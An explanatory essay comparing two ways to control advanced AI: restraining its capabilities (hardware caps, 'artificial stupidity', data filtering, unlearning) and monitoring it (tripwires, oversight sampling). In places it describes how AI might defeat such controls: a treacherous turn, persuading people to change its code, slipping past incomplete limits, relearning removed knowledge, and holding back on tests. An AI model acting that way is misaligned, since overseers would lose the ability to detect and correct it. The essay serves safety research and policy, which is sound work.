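# Limiting what an AI can do or monitoring what it does: two ways to control advanced AI systems

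## The two strategies and the choice between them

People can try to control an advanced AI system by limiting what it can do, or by letting it be capable and monitoring it closely enough to stop it when it does harm. The two approaches have different drawbacks and fail in different ways, and a developer can combine them. Researchers were comparing them well before today's systems existed, but the choice has become practical now that companies give AI systems longer tasks with fewer people watching.

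### What an advanced AI system is

The AI systems discussed here are general-purpose, so one product can summarise a contract, write software and operate a web browser. Each is built around a model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. The model acquires its weights through training rather than having programmers write them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training for policymakers.

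Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The developer feeds it vast amounts of material from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts its weights when it makes mistakes. A run lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

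Reinforcement learning comes later, when the developer sets the model tasks and rewards good results. The reward can be based on which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers also train models to reason in writing before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought. Producing it takes extra computing power when the model is used and helps with harder problems, so a model's ability does not depend only on the computing power used to train it.

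A developer turns a model into an agent by adding software that lets it keep notes, browse the web, run commands and work towards a goal over many steps. The developer can intervene at every stage, from training the model to running the agent. They can limit what the agent can do by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training a smaller model, or giving the agent fewer tools. They can also monitor what it does by reading its chain of thought or logging each command before it runs.

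Such a system can do harm in two ways. People can misuse it, to run scams, write malicious code or get help with a biological weapon. Or the system itself can act in ways that nobody asked for. That includes ordinary malfunction, such as an agent that puts faulty code into service before anyone can step in. It also includes what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. (They have a further category, systemic risks such as lost jobs, which comes from wide use across society more than from the conduct of any one system.)

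### Restraint, monitoring and alignment

Capability restraint is any measure that keeps an AI system less capable than it could be. It can apply to a single system or to a whole field. A built-in limit applies to a single system and is a fixed restriction set by the designer, such as a cap on memory, speed or computing power.

Monitoring means watching a system's inputs, reasoning, internal activity, outputs or actions to detect harm and respond to it. Oversight is monitoring together with the people, rules and powers needed to act on what it finds. For example, a company has monitoring but very little oversight if it keeps excellent logs of what an agent does but nobody is authorised to switch the agent off.

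Both strategies are separate from alignment, which means getting an AI system to have the aims and values its makers intend, so that it would pass up an opportunity to do harm. Restraint removes the opportunity, while monitoring leaves it open but makes it likely that someone will notice and intervene if the system tries to take it. Neither strategy depends on alignment succeeding, which is much of their appeal while developers cannot be sure what aims their models have.

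Monitoring requires someone who is able to watch the model. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that people can then run copies outside any monitored environment and remove the safeguards, and that the developer cannot recall the weights. Only measures built in before release can still constrain such a model, and a determined user can undo some of those by retraining it on harmful examples.

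### Bostrom's capability control

The standard vocabulary for this subject comes from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom divided the methods for controlling such a machine into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it aims at and corresponds roughly to alignment. He divided capability control into four families of methods.

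| Family | What the developer does | Restraint or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Confines the system so that it can affect the world only through a few approved channels | Restraint on the system's reach; the model keeps its skills |
| Incentives | Arranges the system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its own goals | Neither, though handing out rewards requires monitoring |
| Stunting | Runs the system on slow hardware, with little memory or with restricted information | Restraint |
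| Tripwires | Tests the system, perhaps without its knowledge, and shuts it down at signs of danger | Monitoring |

The last column matters to readers who know the current debates because "capability control" in the older literature includes monitoring. An argument for or against it may therefore concern restraint, monitoring or both. IEET, an institute that works on the ethics of technology, published a summary of Bostrom's chapter that lists three things a tripwire can monitor: the system's behaviour, such as an attempt to contact the outside; its abilities, through regular testing; and its internal processing. Developers still monitor all three. Bostrom added that a tripwire's usefulness depends on how people respond to it. If impatient managers switch the system back on after a token fix, it is no safer, even though the tripwire worked.

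Bostrom did not think that capability control could hold a superintelligence for long. A system that is stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one that is stunted too little may find a way around its handicap. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argues that boxing, stunting and tripwires only stall a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer's unrestricted system will soon overtake the controlled one. The post also says that this may be too gloomy, since a controlled system might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might help people reach a more stable position. Much depends on whether people make use of the time they gain by restraining a system.

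### Carlsmith's guards and bars

Carlsmith's later scheme, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), separates the two strategies more cleanly by distinguishing control over an AI's objectives, its capabilities and its circumstances. He illustrates control over circumstances with a contractor called Bob. The person who hires Bob need not share his aims, as long as they pay him for the work, keep him away from the company bank account, and can rely on the law to deter theft. But this arrangement depends on Bob's limitations. If he were a better hacker, he might get into the account anyway, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the law would deter him less. Security and monitoring therefore have to improve as the AI does, and the same safeguard that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's.

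In an essay from a later series on alignment, Carlsmith writes that an AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment. He divides the environment into oversight processes, which are meant to notice and respond to bad behaviour, and all other obstacles to such behaviour. In a prison, for example, the guards provide oversight and the cell bars are a static barrier.

The comparison is useful because guards and bars have opposite weaknesses. Bars need no staff and work continuously, but they block only the exits that the prison's designers thought of. Guards can deal with an escape that the designers did not foresee, provided that they recognise it as an escape, there are enough of them, and they arrive in time. Restraint in the strict sense is like having a weaker prisoner, who is easier to hold with either guards or bars.

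### Three kinds of restraint

The word "limit" covers measures with little in common, and evidence about one kind says little about the others.

Some limits are built into a single system and reduce its general power by capping its memory, speed or computing power. Bostrom calls this stunting, and proposals for "artificial stupidity" retain part of the idea. The designer can impose these limits without anyone else's agreement, but they impair everything the system does, including harmless work.

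Other restraints remove particular abilities and leave the rest alone. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data or try to make a finished model unlearn it. This may make a system less dangerous while keeping it useful. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that is skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It looks much less dangerous than a system skilled at all of these, and about as useful for curing cancer. But he notes that a system that knows only science could still design a virus, and that specialised systems working together can end up behaving like a single general agent.

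The third kind of limit is a ceiling on the training compute or measured ability of the systems developers may train. It binds companies, and it addresses a weakness of the other two kinds. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to keep scaling up the most capable systems, so any safety strategy that works only on weak ones risks becoming outdated. A company can restrain only its own products, but a ceiling on all developers would also restrain its rivals, if someone can enforce it.

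### A claim about where effort goes furthest

Few organisations face an all-or-nothing choice. They have to divide limited engineers, computing power and safety funding between the two strategies. One answer is that a developer who already does some of each would lower the expected harm by moving the next dollar or engineer-hour from hardcoded limits to oversight. This leaves open whether governments should cap training compute, which draws on different resources and powers.

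Carlsmith comes nearest to arguing for the claim about resources. He considers it substantially harder to do without oversight, because a designer must then think of every harmful option an environment offers and close each one in advance. Oversight only has to recognise bad behaviour while it is happening. The argument is plausible, since a list of forbidden commands, for example, is hard to keep complete. But he compares oversight with blocking harmful options, and doesn't compare either with making the AI less capable, so the claim about resources goes beyond what his argument supports.

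Carlsmith's own account also contains reasons for caution. He sees the main difficulty with advanced AI as its potential to use strategies that people could neither anticipate nor recognise as they unfold. Human oversight would then lose the advantage that recommended it, and Carlsmith expects that overseers would need superhuman help from a source they can trust. He is most hopeful about systems that are not yet superintelligent, and for those he calls effective capability control "clearly key". Some restraints are impossible for a full superintelligence by definition, since a system below human level at important mental tasks would not be one. The two strategies may therefore depend on each other over the period that matters most, with restraint keeping systems limited enough for monitors to follow what they do.

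Suppose a company runs a software agent that maintains its customers' programs. The agent takes a million actions a day, such as editing files, running commands, querying databases and sending messages. Nearly all of these actions are harmless. The company has a fixed safety budget, so it cannot spend the money it uses for monitoring the agent on designing and testing limits.

If human reviewers need one minute per action, checking everything would take about 16,700 hours of work a day, or more than 2,000 people on eight-hour shifts. If the company can afford only twenty, they will check 9,600 actions a day, just under 1% of the total. Carlsmith calls this problem oversight scarcity. The obvious response is sampling, but how well it works depends on how many steps the harm requires. If reviewers check a random share *p* of actions and a harmful plan takes *k* actions, the chance that they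 check none of the plan is (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 1% sample, they would miss a plan of a hundred actions 37% of the time, a plan of ten actions 90% of the time, and a single destructive command 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of checking some part of a ten-action plan, the company would have to review about 26% of all actions, which would take about 540 reviewers. These calculations assume that reviewers recognise a harmful action when they see it.

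Review can also be too slow, a problem Carlsmith calls oversight latency. If an agent takes a million actions a day, it takes about 700 in the minute a reviewer spends checking one, and any of those could do damage. AI reviewers help a great deal with both scarcity and latency because they are cheaper and faster than people. Carlsmith therefore considers these problems less fundamental than the difficulty of recognising harm, provided that the company can trust the AI reviewers and will pay for the computing power.

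A built-in limit has neither problem. If the company takes away the agent's permission to delete customer databases, the restriction applies to all million actions and takes effect before any harm occurs. Setting it up may take an engineer an afternoon. However, the limit doesn't stop the agent from corrupting data without deleting it. It also blocks every legitimate deletion, so customers have to wait for a person to do it. These delays recur daily and never appear in the safety budget, which can make limits look less burdensome than they are.

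## Limiting memory, speed and computing power inside the system

Taking away an agent's permission to delete databases blocks one kind of action but leaves the agent as capable as before. A designer can also make the system itself less capable. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) develops this idea most fully. It proposes limiting an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle the whole range of mental tasks that people can, to the level of an average person or below.

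The proposal is dated because it came before today's language models and covers only an AGI that emulates the parts of the human brain with neural networks. Developers instead trained networks on text, without trying to copy the brain part by part. The paper is still useful because it gives numerical limits that can be checked against existing machines.

The phrase "artificial stupidity" comes from chatbots and video games. Programmers gave chatbots typing errors to make them seem human, and game designers made computer opponents miss their first shot so that the player would notice the attack. Trazzi and Yampolskiy adapted this idea as a safety measure. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match a person's ability.

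### Human limits as a template

The method starts with estimates of what a brain can do. To estimate storage, Trazzi and Yampolskiy multiply about 100 billion neurons by some 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons) each. At one bit per synapse, this comes to 5 × 10^14 bits, and they set the upper bound at 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. They admit that the one-bit assumption is rough, since neuroscientists do not know exactly how synapses encode information. For computing power and speed, they rely on Bostrom, who estimated that the brain performs at most about 10^17 operations a second. He also noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a 2 GHz chip runs two billion cycles a second.

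People can use only a little of this capacity at any moment. They hold about seven items in working memory, and they take longer to decide when they have more options. The paper bases design rules on these observations.

| Quantity | Estimate for people | Rule for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | Up to 10^15 bits | Far less: 10^7 bits may be enough, and more than 10 Gb is unsafe |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers to items in long-term storage |
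| Operations | At most about 10^17 a second | No more than a person |
| Processing time | Up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image | Artificial delays that grow with the difficulty of the image or decision |
| Clock speed | About 200 Hz at most | No figure, because brains do far more in parallel than chips |

The storage rule is the most specific and the weakest. Its lower figure comes from Alan Turing's 1950 paper proposing the imitation game, now called the Turing test. In the game, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Trazzi and Yampolskiy read Turing as estimating that 10^7 bits would be enough to pass. But in the passage they quote, Turing says that a memory of that size could be built with the techniques of 1950, and that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 bits.

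The upper figure is based on the size of Wikipedia. The paper puts the compressed text of the English edition at about 12 Gb, growing by 1 Gb a year. According to the paper, a system with 10 Gb of storage could keep an offline copy and would be "qualitatively superintelligent" because it would have direct access to all human knowledge. That is a strange standard, since anyone with a phone can look things up in Wikipedia. The storage limit also gives no protection if the system can read Wikipedia online.

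The units are also unclear. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and the paper writes 10^7 bits as 10 Mb, but Wikipedia's size is in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. The limit could therefore be 10 gigabytes or 1.25 gigabytes. *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), a shorter restatement by the same two authors, repeats the limit with the same ambiguity.

### Software rules and borrowed biases

Trazzi and Yampolskiy do not claim that hardware caps are enough. They borrow Bostrom's distinction between a superintelligence that thinks faster than people, one made of many smaller minds working together, and one that thinks better. A hardware cap addresses the first, but it does not stop a system from thinking better. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and its methods may not be the most efficient, so an AGI could do fewer operations than a person and get more out of each. It could also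 buy computing power online.

They therefore add software rules that forbid the system to rewrite its own code, or encryption that makes rewriting harder. They expect the system to fail if it tries to talk someone into changing the code instead, because an AI of at most human intelligence would lack superhuman powers of persuasion. This argument is circular, because the hardware caps work only if software stops the system from becoming superintelligent by other means, and the software rules work only if the system is not superintelligent. Besides, human con artists persuade people even without superhuman powers.

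The oddest part of the plan is to build in fourteen human biases taken from Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases. The planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things will take, would stop the AGI from successfully planning a takeover. Functional fixedness, the failure to see new uses for familiar objects, would stop it from hacking anything. Conservatism would make it keep its original values. The paper doesn't explain how to install any of these biases, and most would do as much harm as good. A system that cannot plan a takeover will also struggle to plan hospital staff schedules, and conservatism would also preserve any bad values the system started with. The paper does warn that some of the biases lead to irrational behaviour and that designers should use them with caution.

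Even this plan, the fullest for built-in limits, includes some monitoring. Supervisors would see which processes were running and how much computing power each task took, and the system could not erase its logs. This is meant to catch what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough.

The paper concedes other major limitations. A ban on self-improvement may be very hard to enforce and could conflict with corrigibility, the property of letting people correct the system. It may be impossible to build a general intelligence under such tight constraints, and the method cannot be extended to make a safe superintelligence. A complete specification of human limits is also out of reach for now. A program that had one would know which questions a person could answer in a given time and what the answers would probably be, so it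 could pass an unrestricted Turing test. Writing the specification is therefore at least as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence. The paper instead proposes caps on the quantities that can be estimated.

### What fits under the caps today

Developers often compress language models to 4 bits per parameter, or weight. At that size, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 32 billion bits, or 4 gigabytes. If the limit is 10 gigabytes, a model can have up to 20 billion parameters, but if it is 10 gigabits, the maximum is about 2.5 billion.

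Even the stricter reading leaves room for useful systems. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a model for phones and smart glasses that takes up 173 megabytes, or 1.4 gigabits, when compressed. In that form it solves 53% of a standard set of school maths problems and 54% of a set of short programming tasks. These scores are modest, yet the model is about 140 times too big for the 10^7-bit store that Trazzi and Yampolskiy thought might be enough for an AGI. A store of that size would hold only 2.5 million parameters. Their lower figure appears to rule out useful language models, although their upper figure would allow quite capable ones.

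On the looser reading, the models are much stronger. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a phone app in which the Gemma 4 E2B model takes up 2.6 gigabytes. In Google's own tests, reported in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), that model performs roughly as well as the company's earlier Gemma 3 27B, which has ten times as many parameters. Alibaba's Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scores 76% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The version with 9 billion scores 82%, slightly higher than an OpenAI model with 120 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the two Qwen models would need about 2 and 4.5 gigabytes. Compression can lower scores, though the Alibaba phone model lost less than half a point on average.

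A storage cap of roughly 10 gigabytes looks more like a delay than a permanent limit on ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists GPT-4 as of June 2023 at 1.8 trillion parameters and 31% on GPQA Diamond. Even at 4 bits per parameter, that model would need 900 gigabytes, ninety times the cap. A model that fits under the same cap now scores more than twice as high. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a single top gaming chip matched the best models overall from six to twelve months earlier. It cautions that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. Some of the models in that comparison would also need around 16 gigabytes, which exceeds the cap.

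A cap on working memory has also become less restrictive. Most language models keep a record of the conversation that grows as it gets longer. *EdgeRock* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model, converted from a Qwen model, whose record stays the same size however long it works. It scores 83% on recent exams from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, against 86% for the original. It loses more on GPQA Diamond, falling from 77% to 65%, and on a coding test, falling from 76% to 62%, but it gains on two broad tests of knowledge. The fixed record is far larger than two or three pointers, so these results don't test the 2018 rule, but they do show that a model can reason well without memory that keeps growing.

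The limit of 10^17 operations a second restricts a running model even less. A data-centre chip from around 2022 can do up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so a hundred of them reach the estimate for the brain. An 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce each token, or word fragment, so the limit would in principle allow about six million tokens a second. Moving data between memory and processor wastes much of that capacity, but even at 1% efficiency the model would produce some 60,000 tokens a second, enough for many copies to work at once. Trazzi and Yampolskiy expected their limits on storage and memory access to keep the system well below 10^17, but they could not say how fast people retrieve information, which they would need to know to set a limit on access.

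A developer who relies on such caps may not notice when they stop working. For example, a machine may still be limited to 10 gigabytes of storage, but a better-trained model running on it can do things that last year's could not. The developer can find this out only by testing what the system can do, and must then either lower the cap or accept the extra ability.

Artificial delay has held up better, because it limits how quickly a system acts, however clever the system is. Suppose the company with the software agent made it wait a minute between actions. A reviewer could then check each action before the next one, so harm could no longer happen faster than review. But the agent would take only 1,440 actions a day, so the company would need about 700 agents to do the same million actions, and reviewing them would take as many hours as it would without the delay.

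### Who would accept a cap

A common objection to the proposal is that it works only if everyone adopts it. Each developer gains by making its own AI a little smarter than its competitors', so a voluntary cap puts whoever keeps to it at a disadvantage. The proposal's defenders replied that they saw the method as a way to contain a system during safety testing, and that a developer who skips the testing is a separate problem. They also suggested that several AGIs of less than human ability could help people design safer ones.

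This reply makes the proposal easier to defend but much narrower. A laboratory can test a weakened system without asking its rivals to do anything. But if the danger is a treacherous turn, good behaviour from the weakened version is poor evidence about the full one, since a system planning such a turn would behave well while weak. If the developer kept the cap after testing, the original objection would apply again, unless a government also restricted the developer's rivals, for example by limiting training runs.

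### The search for a safe machine

In the forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Cogliati asked which existing computers are too weak to run a dangerous AGI. He modeled his approach on nuclear criticality safety, which engineers use to work out how much uranium they can safely keep in one place. He wanted a similar function for computers that would take a machine's design, speed, memory and running time and return whether the machine is too weak to run such an AGI.

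He could rate computers only at the ends of the scale. He judged the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, almost certainly safe. Its memory could not hold an uncompressed vocabulary of 20,000 words or a simulation of a 10 × 10 × 10 block of molecules, so a program on it could neither speak fluently nor model its surroundings well enough to escape. He considered the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1975, with 8 megabytes, probably safe, since programmers have had that much power for decades without producing an AGI. At the other end, he judged IBM's 2011 Watson computer probably dangerous and any of the ten largest supercomputers almost certainly so. He marked the Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobbyist's board with 4 gigabytes that falls between these extremes, "unknown".

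Cogliati's most dangerous machine is 2.4 trillion times as fast as his safest. People can also connect many permitted machines into a forbidden one, which makes it even harder to draw a line between safe and dangerous. Cogliati thought the legal limit would have to be at least a thousand times below the level believed safe, and concluded that desktop computers should probably be substantially weaker than a Raspberry Pi. His argument from fluent language is also weaker now for machines in the middle of the range. The Alibaba team designed its phone model to run in under 300 megabytes of memory, less than a tenth of what the Raspberry Pi has.

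*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, calls for much the same function, in the form of upper and lower bounds on a system's abilities given its computing resources. In its example, when a law student fails an exam, we would blame ability if the student had a poor memory and read slowly, but suspect a lack of motivation if the student was known to have an excellent memory. Such bounds could help evaluators tell whether an AI that does badly on a test is weak or holding back. But the survey found no satisfactory theory of rational thinking under computational limits, which would be needed to set a hardware limit without guessing.

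Guesses about how much computing power a human-level AI would need differ enormously. Steve Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), argued that 10^14 operations a second is a very conservative upper bound for an AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. One high-end gaming PC could do about that many at the time, and he gave 75% odds that such a PC could run this AI at human speed. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17, three thousand times higher, for what Byrnes considers a lower standard of intelligence.

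Byrnes also disputes how Trazzi and Yampolskiy count memory. He thinks many synapses take part in calculations that use the same piece of stored information, so counting synapses greatly overestimates how much a person knows. He first put an adult's knowledge at no more than about 10 gigabytes, then raised the figure to 100 after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised some 9,000 books. Even that is less than a thousandth of the 10^15 bits that Trazzi and Yampolskiy took as their ceiling. Byrnes calls all of these rough estimates. His greatest worry is that researchers may miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and need far more hardware to compensate. If he is right, an effective cap would have to cover computers that people already have at home.

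Cogliati later noticed that a lower cap could be worse. In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, he supposes that any AGI needs at least some amount of hardware *A*, and that an ethical one, which avoids harming others, needs at least *E*. *E* cannot be smaller than *A*, because an ethical AGI is still an AGI, and he expects it to be larger because working out what would harm others takes extra hardware. A cap below *A* prevents every AGI, but a government that lowers its cap from above *E* to between *A* and *E* rules out ethical AGI while still allowing the unethical kind.

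Cogliati's example of a proposed limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI suggested restricting hardware that performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second or more, which is above Byrnes's estimate and below the Metaculus median. One commenter replied that the gap hardly matters because an AGI built with today's knowledge has almost no chance of being ethical at any size. Cogliati accepts that his argument fails if that chance is practically zero. He also notes that the argument concerns the odds once somebody has built an AGI, and that more computing power makes building one more likely. A lower cap could therefore reduce the total risk, even inside the gap. Nobody knows where *A* or *E* lies, so a government cannot use the argument to decide whether to raise or lower its limit.

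### Whether intelligence is the right thing to limit

All these proposals assume that danger rises with ability. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) contrast that assumption with a rival view they call "eternal creativity". Yampolskiy contributed to both views, and the paper presents them as alternatives for debate without choosing between them.

Artificial stupidity and eternal creativity disagree first about what makes a system hard to control. Artificial stupidity focuses on how well the system performs compared with people, while eternal creativity focuses on whether it can consciously create and understand explanations. A system that can do this is unpredictable at any level of intelligence, because nobody can foresee knowledge that does not exist yet. On this view, such an AI would be uncontrollable and would deserve rights like a person's, but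 none exists, and present systems are controllable however well they perform. Artificial stupidity therefore recommends restricting AI and matching its hardware to the brain's, whereas eternal creativity recommends enhancing the abilities of people and machines together and continuing to correct the errors that result.

The rival view is right that the number of operations a system can perform is a poor guide to what it will come up with, which is a real weakness of brain-sized caps. But its own dividing line is harder to use, because a developer can measure memory and test performance but has no agreed test for conscious understanding. The assurance that present systems are controllable also does little to help the company with the software agent, since an agent that understands nothing can still cause the company to lose its customers' data.

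## Removing particular abilities from a model

Caps on memory and speed weaken everything a system does, so a developer worried about one ability, such as giving expert help with biological weapons, may prefer to remove only that ability. Most of the research concerns biology, chemistry, nuclear physics and computer security, where much of the danger comes from facts that a model learns from text.

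### Three places to intervene

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the methods by where the developer intervenes. The developer can control the training data so that the model never learns the ability. They can change the model's weights, by training it to refuse certain requests or by trying to make it unlearn what it knows. Or they can put guardrails around the finished system, such as filters on requests and answers, which are a form of monitoring. The paper uses "capability control" for all of these methods, so the term covers monitoring as well as restraint, as it did for Bostrom.

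Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to treat capability control as a goal separate from alignment. What an aligned model should do depends on the context, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. A hard limit on detailed help with making a disease deadlier would apply whatever reason the user gave.

A model that doesn't show an ability may still have it. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore distinguish suppression, which hides an ability, from removal, which erases it. Refusal training mostly suppresses abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports the argument that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

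Ordinary tests cannot distinguish suppression from removal, because the model gets the questions wrong either way. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, propose a stricter standard for the word "unlearning". If a developer trained a model on a dataset *D* and wants it to forget a part *F*, the developer has succeeded if the altered model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on *D* without *F*. A model that never saw *F* may still get some answers partly right because of what it learned from other documents. A model that refuses every question therefore gets a better score for forgetting, even though it is further from the standard. By this definition, most of what researchers call unlearning is suppression.

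### Filtering the training data

Filtering has five steps: define the topic, classify the documents, remove those that match, train a new model, and test it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) completed all five steps in *Deep Ignorance* and released the resulting models.

The researchers wanted a model that lacked the biological knowledge needed to make a weapon. As a safer stand-in for that knowledge, they used the topics of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They based the filter on 24,453 documents about these topics.

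A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from the collection, and a simple program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones for use in training. Both stages together took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The stricter of the two filters skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had flagged. This was 8.42% of the total in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The milder filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

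The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the models trained on filtered data, it repeated some of the text so that they trained on as many tokens as an unfiltered model.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing gets 25%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably lower their scores on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

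O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models further on the missing subject to test how long the effect of filtering would last. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. That is only about 0.05% of the text in the original training. The team acknowledges that this is not a lot, and expects finding good material to be the greater obstacle, since WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) take the same result to be the amount of training needed to restore the knowledge, and think the computing would cost very little.

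Filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with a particular scientific abstract at hand, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. A technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, made them much worse at this. However, no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied text. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use this weakness by giving only trusted customers' copies access to a library of sensitive material.

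### Newer methods and the leading laboratories

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the margin over chance. It caused no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. But the unfiltered model beat guessing by fewer than nine points, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose, and the experiment is weak evidence about the models that worry people most.

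Filtering by document is crude, because a harmless article can contain a harmful paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to remove it while preserving biology. The most effective version replaced each medical token with a blank. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For a model trained with whole documents filtered out, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One filtered model, asked about a medical condition, wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but not in other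 subjects.

Retraining is expensive, particularly for a developer who wants one model for the public, another for virologists and a third for security researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method that produces several versions of a model from one training run. GRAM adds small modules to the network, one set for each sensitive subject. During training, text on virology always updates the virology modules but updates the rest of the network only some of the time, so much of what the model learns about virology ends up in those modules. Switching them off removes that knowledge. In a test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, one GRAM run did about as well as five separate runs on filtered data. When Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, announced the results, it had not applied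 the method to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of leading models.

In these experiments, filtering worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues in models with 50 million to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model's skill in any subject is mostly general knowledge of language, which filtering doesn't remove, while a large model learns more that is specific to the subject. But even the *Deep Ignorance* models are about 260 times smaller than GPT-4, based on Epoch AI's figure for its size. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

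The leading companies could settle the question, but they publish little about their training data. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of a model whose weights it released. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Not every developer filters for weapons knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

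### Unlearning

A developer who has already trained a model can try to make it unlearn a subject. They collect a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. They then train the model on an objective that trades one against the other. RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford used for comparison, minimises a quantity of roughly this form:

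‖*h*(*f*) − *c*·*u*‖² + *α*·‖*h*(*r*) − *h*₀(*r*)‖²

Here *h* is the model's internal activity as it reads a text, and *h*₀ is the original model's. *f* is a text from the forget set, *r* is a text from the retain set, *u* is a random direction and *c* is a fixed size. The first term pushes the model's activity on forget texts towards something meaningless, while the second keeps its activity on retain texts close to the original. The developer chooses *α*. If *α* is too low, the model also loses harmless abilities, and if it is too high, the model keeps more of what it should forget.

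A model can satisfy this formula by learning to block the knowledge rather than losing it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that previously idle parameters start to suppress the knowledge, which easily resurfaces. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. When Roland and colleagues tried a different unlearning method, a little further training undid most of its effect.

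The size of filtering's advantage is less certain. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning the removed subject took 13 times as much training text after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues, who also filtered documents, found that filtering did more than ten times better than the other safeguards they tried. The two studies differ in subject, model size and the safeguard they compared with filtering, so neither study's figures reliably predict how much filtering would help in another model.

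### How removal fails and how the failure shows

Filtering fails most obviously when the filter misses a document. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned basic French from occasional phrases in them. Roland and colleagues tested a more serious case by leaving half of their training data unlabelled. After ordinary filtering, the model predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. With GRAM, it did only as well as an unfiltered model does after 60%, probably because a module that has begun to specialise in a subject also absorbs much of the unlabelled text about it.

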